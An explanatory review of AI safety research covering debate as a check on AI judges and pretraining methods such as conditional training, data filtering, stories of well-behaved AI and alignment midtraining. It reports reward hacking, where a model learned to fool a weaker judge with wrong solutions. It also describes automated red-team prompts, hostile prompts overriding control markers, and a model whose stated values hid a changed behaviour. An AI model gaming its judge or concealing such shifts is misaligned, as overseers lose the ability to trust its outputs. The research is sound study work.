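Hiding a story from the judge gives the debater more information, but an advanced AI system might also reason better than its judge, and showing the judge more text wouldn't fix that. To study this difference in reasoning ability, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed model judges a full programming or logic problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. In the comparison, only the model that had proposed the answer argued for it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a view it didn't hold.

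Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pairing where debate made no significant difference, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

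Debate was originally a proposal for training, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it that way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

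The critic, however, needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. The human judges in the single-turn study showed the same bias, but less strongly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported new results with human judges and no hidden text. Its five human experiments had 507 participants in total. In the main debate condition, people chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3%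 to 48.8%.

The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debate group's first answers were worse than guessing. Random changes to those answers would have moved the group toward 50% but not past it, so the debates probably helped. Even so, the final accuracy of 57.6% is far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached on QuALITY with verified quotations.

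Model judges had mixed results in the same study. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Unlike the human judges, these models already knew most of the answers. The humans depended on the debaters for facts, much as judges had in the debates where the story was hidden from them.

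## Using human preferences from the start of training

Developers usually pretrain a language model on text that includes insults, private addresses and badly written code, then correct its behavior afterward. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it works better to guide the model with human preferences throughout pretraining, so that there is less to correct.

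Phang is the sixth of its eight authors. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) credits Ethan Perez with the initial idea. Korbak turned the idea into an experiment, ran most of the experiment and wrote the paper. Phang was one of four co-authors who gave feedback throughout.

Deleting objectionable text before training leaves the model with less to learn from, and earlier research had found that it could worsen social biases. Korbak and colleagues therefore looked for ways to let a model learn from such text without imitating it, an approach they call pretraining with human feedback (PHF).

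### The standard objective and five alternatives

Every version of PHF needs a reward function, R, which scores each segment of a document. A segment is a sentence or a line of code. Standard pretraining, known as maximum likelihood, ignores the scores. For a document x with segments x₁ to xₙ, it adjusts the model to maximize

log π(x) = Σᵢ log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a segment after reading the earlier ones. This is ordinary next-token prediction, with the tokens grouped into segments.

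Conditional training puts a marker cᵢ before each segment. The marker means "good" if R(xᵢ) reaches a chosen threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model then learns to predict the markers and the text together, maximizing

log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

To generate text with the finished model, the user begins the prompt with the good marker. The model was also trained on the bad text, but it learned to predict such text after the other marker.

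Reward-weighted regression uses no markers. It multiplies each segment's contribution by a number that grows with its score:

Σᵢ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) · log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A smaller β makes the score matter more.

Suppose a document contains the sentences "The bridge closes at nine tonight" and "Only a moron would drive over it." A toxicity classifier gives the first a 0.0003 probability of being toxic and the second 0.9. The reward is the negative of that probability, so the sentences get rewards of −0.0003 and −0.9. In the toxicity experiments, the cutoff was a probability of about 0.00056, so conditional training labels the first sentence good and the second bad. Reward-weighting, with the β of 1 used in those experiments, gives the first a weight of 0.9997 and the second a weight of 0.41, so the model still learns to write insults. Even a sentence with a toxicity probability of 1 would keep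 a weight of 0.37.

Advantage-weighted regression refines this by also training the model to predict the score of the segment it is reading. Each token's weight then depends on how far the actual score exceeds the prediction. Filtering drops documents whose average score is too low and repeats the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Unlikelihood training handles good segments as usual but lowers the probability of each token in bad ones.

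### Setup and scoring

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and following PEP 8, the Python style guide. The first two used documents from The Pile, and the third used Python files from GitHub.

The study used automatic scorers instead of having people rate text: a classifier trained on online comments, a detector of personal information, and a program that counts style violations. The same scorers graded 4,096 samples from each finished model. The results therefore show only how well each method did according to its scorer, and a model could score well by exploiting the scorer's errors.

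The personal-information detector shows how much a scorer can differ from the preference it represents. It flagged email addresses and social security numbers, but also the names of people, places and organizations. One detected item was enough for a sentence to count as bad. "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" would probably have counted as two privacy violations, because it names a person and a place. A model could therefore lower its score by avoiding history and geography.

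### What conditional training achieved

On toxicity, the average misalignment score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about thirteen times lower. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

To check for lost ability, the team measured how much the models' predictions differed from those of GPT-3, or from those of a similar code model for the Python task. Across the three tasks, only conditional training was never beaten by another PHF method on both this measure and misalignment in the same task. It was also slightly better than standard training at predicting the last word of a passage, and of the PHF methods it came closest to standard training on the GLUE language tests. Its samples were somewhat less varied.

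Code was the exception, as conditional training did worse than standard training on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Three of the other methods matched or beat conditional training there, but only filtering closed the gap with standard training, and only when a model had 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering also had the best or second-best misalignment score on every task, but its predictions moved furthest from the reference model's on personal information and Python style.

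The two weighting methods reduced misalignment only slightly, as expected from the arithmetic in the example. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but left the model very poor at the last-word test, perhaps because insulting sentences also contain many ordinary words.

The team also used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out bad text, keeping the most successful ones as examples for the next round. Most models pretrained with feedback resisted these prompts much better than the standard model, but their resistance fell over ten rounds with no sign of leveling off. Some individual results were also worse than the averages suggest. On personal information, the most damaging prompt listed for the conditionally trained model drew responses scoring 0.058, worse than the 0.036 for the standard model.

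### The comparison with later correction

For the main question, the team took standard models partway through training and switched them to training with feedback. One set switched halfway, leaving about 1.6 billion tokens for fine-tuning, and the other switched after 90% of the data. On personal information, the final scores were:

| When feedback began | Tokens trained with feedback | Misalignment score |
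|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Halfway | About 1.6 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% | About 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

The paper's text gives the shortest run as 3.3 billion tokens. This must be a mistake, because 3.3 billion is the whole training budget, and the run is listed as 300 million tokens in the paper's setup and 330 million in its figures. The text also describes the advantage over the shortest run as two- to threefold, but it is about 1.8 times based on the scores above.

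The table also shows the comparison's main weakness, which is that the model that had feedback earliest also had the most of it, so the benefit of starting early can't be separated from the benefit of more feedback. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. The shortest run was also at a disadvantage when it used conditional training, because the two new markers made the model worse for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the run. But both runs gave fine-tuning a far larger share of training than usual, which should have helped it.

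The fine-tuning was all supervised, meaning that the models learned from existing text. The team also tried reinforcement learning, the method behind most chatbots, but left those runs out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. This may have been due more to the difficulty of tuning reinforcement learning on a tiny model than to the method itself, but it leaves the paper with no evidence that PHF beats what companies were doing. The models were also too small to follow instructions, and a program could check all three preferences sentence by sentence, which is much harder to do for a preference like honesty.

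### Tags and filters in larger models

Google soon used a similar technique in PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues note that the model got good results on toxicity with control markers in only a fraction of its pretraining data.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a tag at random through harmful passages and never in safe ones, so the model learned to expect the tag where text was turning harmful. When the model writes, a search program compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag. The researchers also rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and added examples of refusals and moral lessons.

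To see whether the effects lasted, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on school mathematics problems and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
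| All of these plus tags and the search program | 8.4% |

Before the mathematics training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request because they had been through ordinary safety fine-tuning. A little harmless training undid much of this in the standard model. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning didn't help much, as harmful requests still succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the tags were used in pretraining. This supports the 2023 paper's claim better than its own fine-tuning comparison does, since the models were larger and had to keep their behavior through later training. But the lowest figure depends on the search program, which anyone running an open model can switch off.

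The second row seems inconsistent with the 2023 results, where filtering did well, probably because the two studies measured different things. Korbak and colleagues mostly counted how often a model produced bad text unprompted, and a model that has seen few insults will write few. Maini and colleagues tested whether a model would refuse a harmful request, which may require the model to recognize that the request is harmful.

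Filtering works much better for removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach the knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, whereas a few hundred steps could usually undo earlier safeguards. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

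O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can remove specialist knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise facts. This hypothesis fits the results of all three studies.

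### Training text about AI behavior

Another approach adds text describing the desired behavior to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up expectations about how AI systems behave from the text about them in its training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice.

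They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered this to 31%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The stories of well-behaved AI worked equally well on questions from sources the team had not used to write any of the stories, lowering the rate from 40% to 6%.

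The difference remained after both models received the same fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on the good stories. The model trained on the stories scored two to four percentage points lower on general ability tests. The stories also did not prevent "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

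These numbers come from two-option questions, and the stories described similar dilemmas along with the right choice. Picking the better of two options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size can't do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they measured tendencies rather than what a model could accomplish.

### How early the training has to start

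Tice and colleagues' results weaken the case for starting at the beginning. When they added the good stories only in the last 1% of base-model training, using a tenth as much invented text, the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added stories throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating the first 99% of base-model training.

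*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested when to introduce the *Safety Pretraining* methods. The 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on rewritten pages, refusals and tags either from the start or after training on only safe text for the first 20% or 60%. With ordinary text generation, the models that began at 20% or 60% were the safest before fine-tuning. With the search program that watches for the tag, starting immediately was best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Models trained on only safe text throughout were again the least safe before fine-tuning.

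In the 2023 paper, starting feedback early probably helped largely because the model received more feedback. Adding preferences late in pretraining can still have a large effect, at least on models with a few billion parameters.

### Whether the effects last

Adding such material between pretraining and fine-tuning is now called alignment midtraining, and the evidence on how long its effects last is mixed. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, only one of which had midtraining. The midtrained version's good behavior eroded much less during later training on unrelated, harmless data, though this was a single run.

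The most serious contrary evidence comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, who used models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading jobs to ships' crews. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow a fairness charter. It then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair and cheapest choices later conflicted, it chose the fair crew 90% of the time.

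The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favor the cheapest crew over the fair one. The rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a smaller model answering without written reasoning, midtraining raised fair choices by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues also cite a 2026 OpenAI study, led by Korbak, which found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear during training for reasoning. These findings matter for the 2023 proposal because today's leading models go through much more reinforcement learning than the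 models Korbak and colleagues tested then.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, relied mainly on one artificial task, and expect that AI companies have better training methods. Still, having a few contradictory examples among thousands is a realistic problem. The results make sense together if midtraining mainly determines what a model does when later training gives no clear direction. Later training on harmless mathematics or chat data doesn't change that default, but even a small amount of contrary data replaces it.

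### Separating the instruction from the text

Conditional training has a related weakness when a model is in use. The marker for good text is a single token in the same input as the prompt, so a long hostile prompt can outweigh it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to guess from the preceding text which kind of page it is continuing, so whoever writes that text controls the guess.

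Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives its instructions through a separate network, which the text-generating part can read from but can't change. It uses 844 labels instead of two, and each can be used to encourage or discourage a particular feature in the text that follows. The researchers took these features from the internal activity of another language model. During pretraining, they also spliced unrelated passages together so that the earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

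Mancelle-3B followed its controls more reliably than comparable open models followed prompts, and it resisted hostile prompts that worked on those models. Its larger vocabulary of labels also eases a problem with the 2023 method, which fixes the definition of "good" before the most expensive stage of training. Under that method, a developer who later changed the definition would have to score the data and pretrain again. A user of Mancelle-3B can instead choose a different combination of labels. However, the model's later training was all supervised fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether the controls would still work after reinforcement learning.
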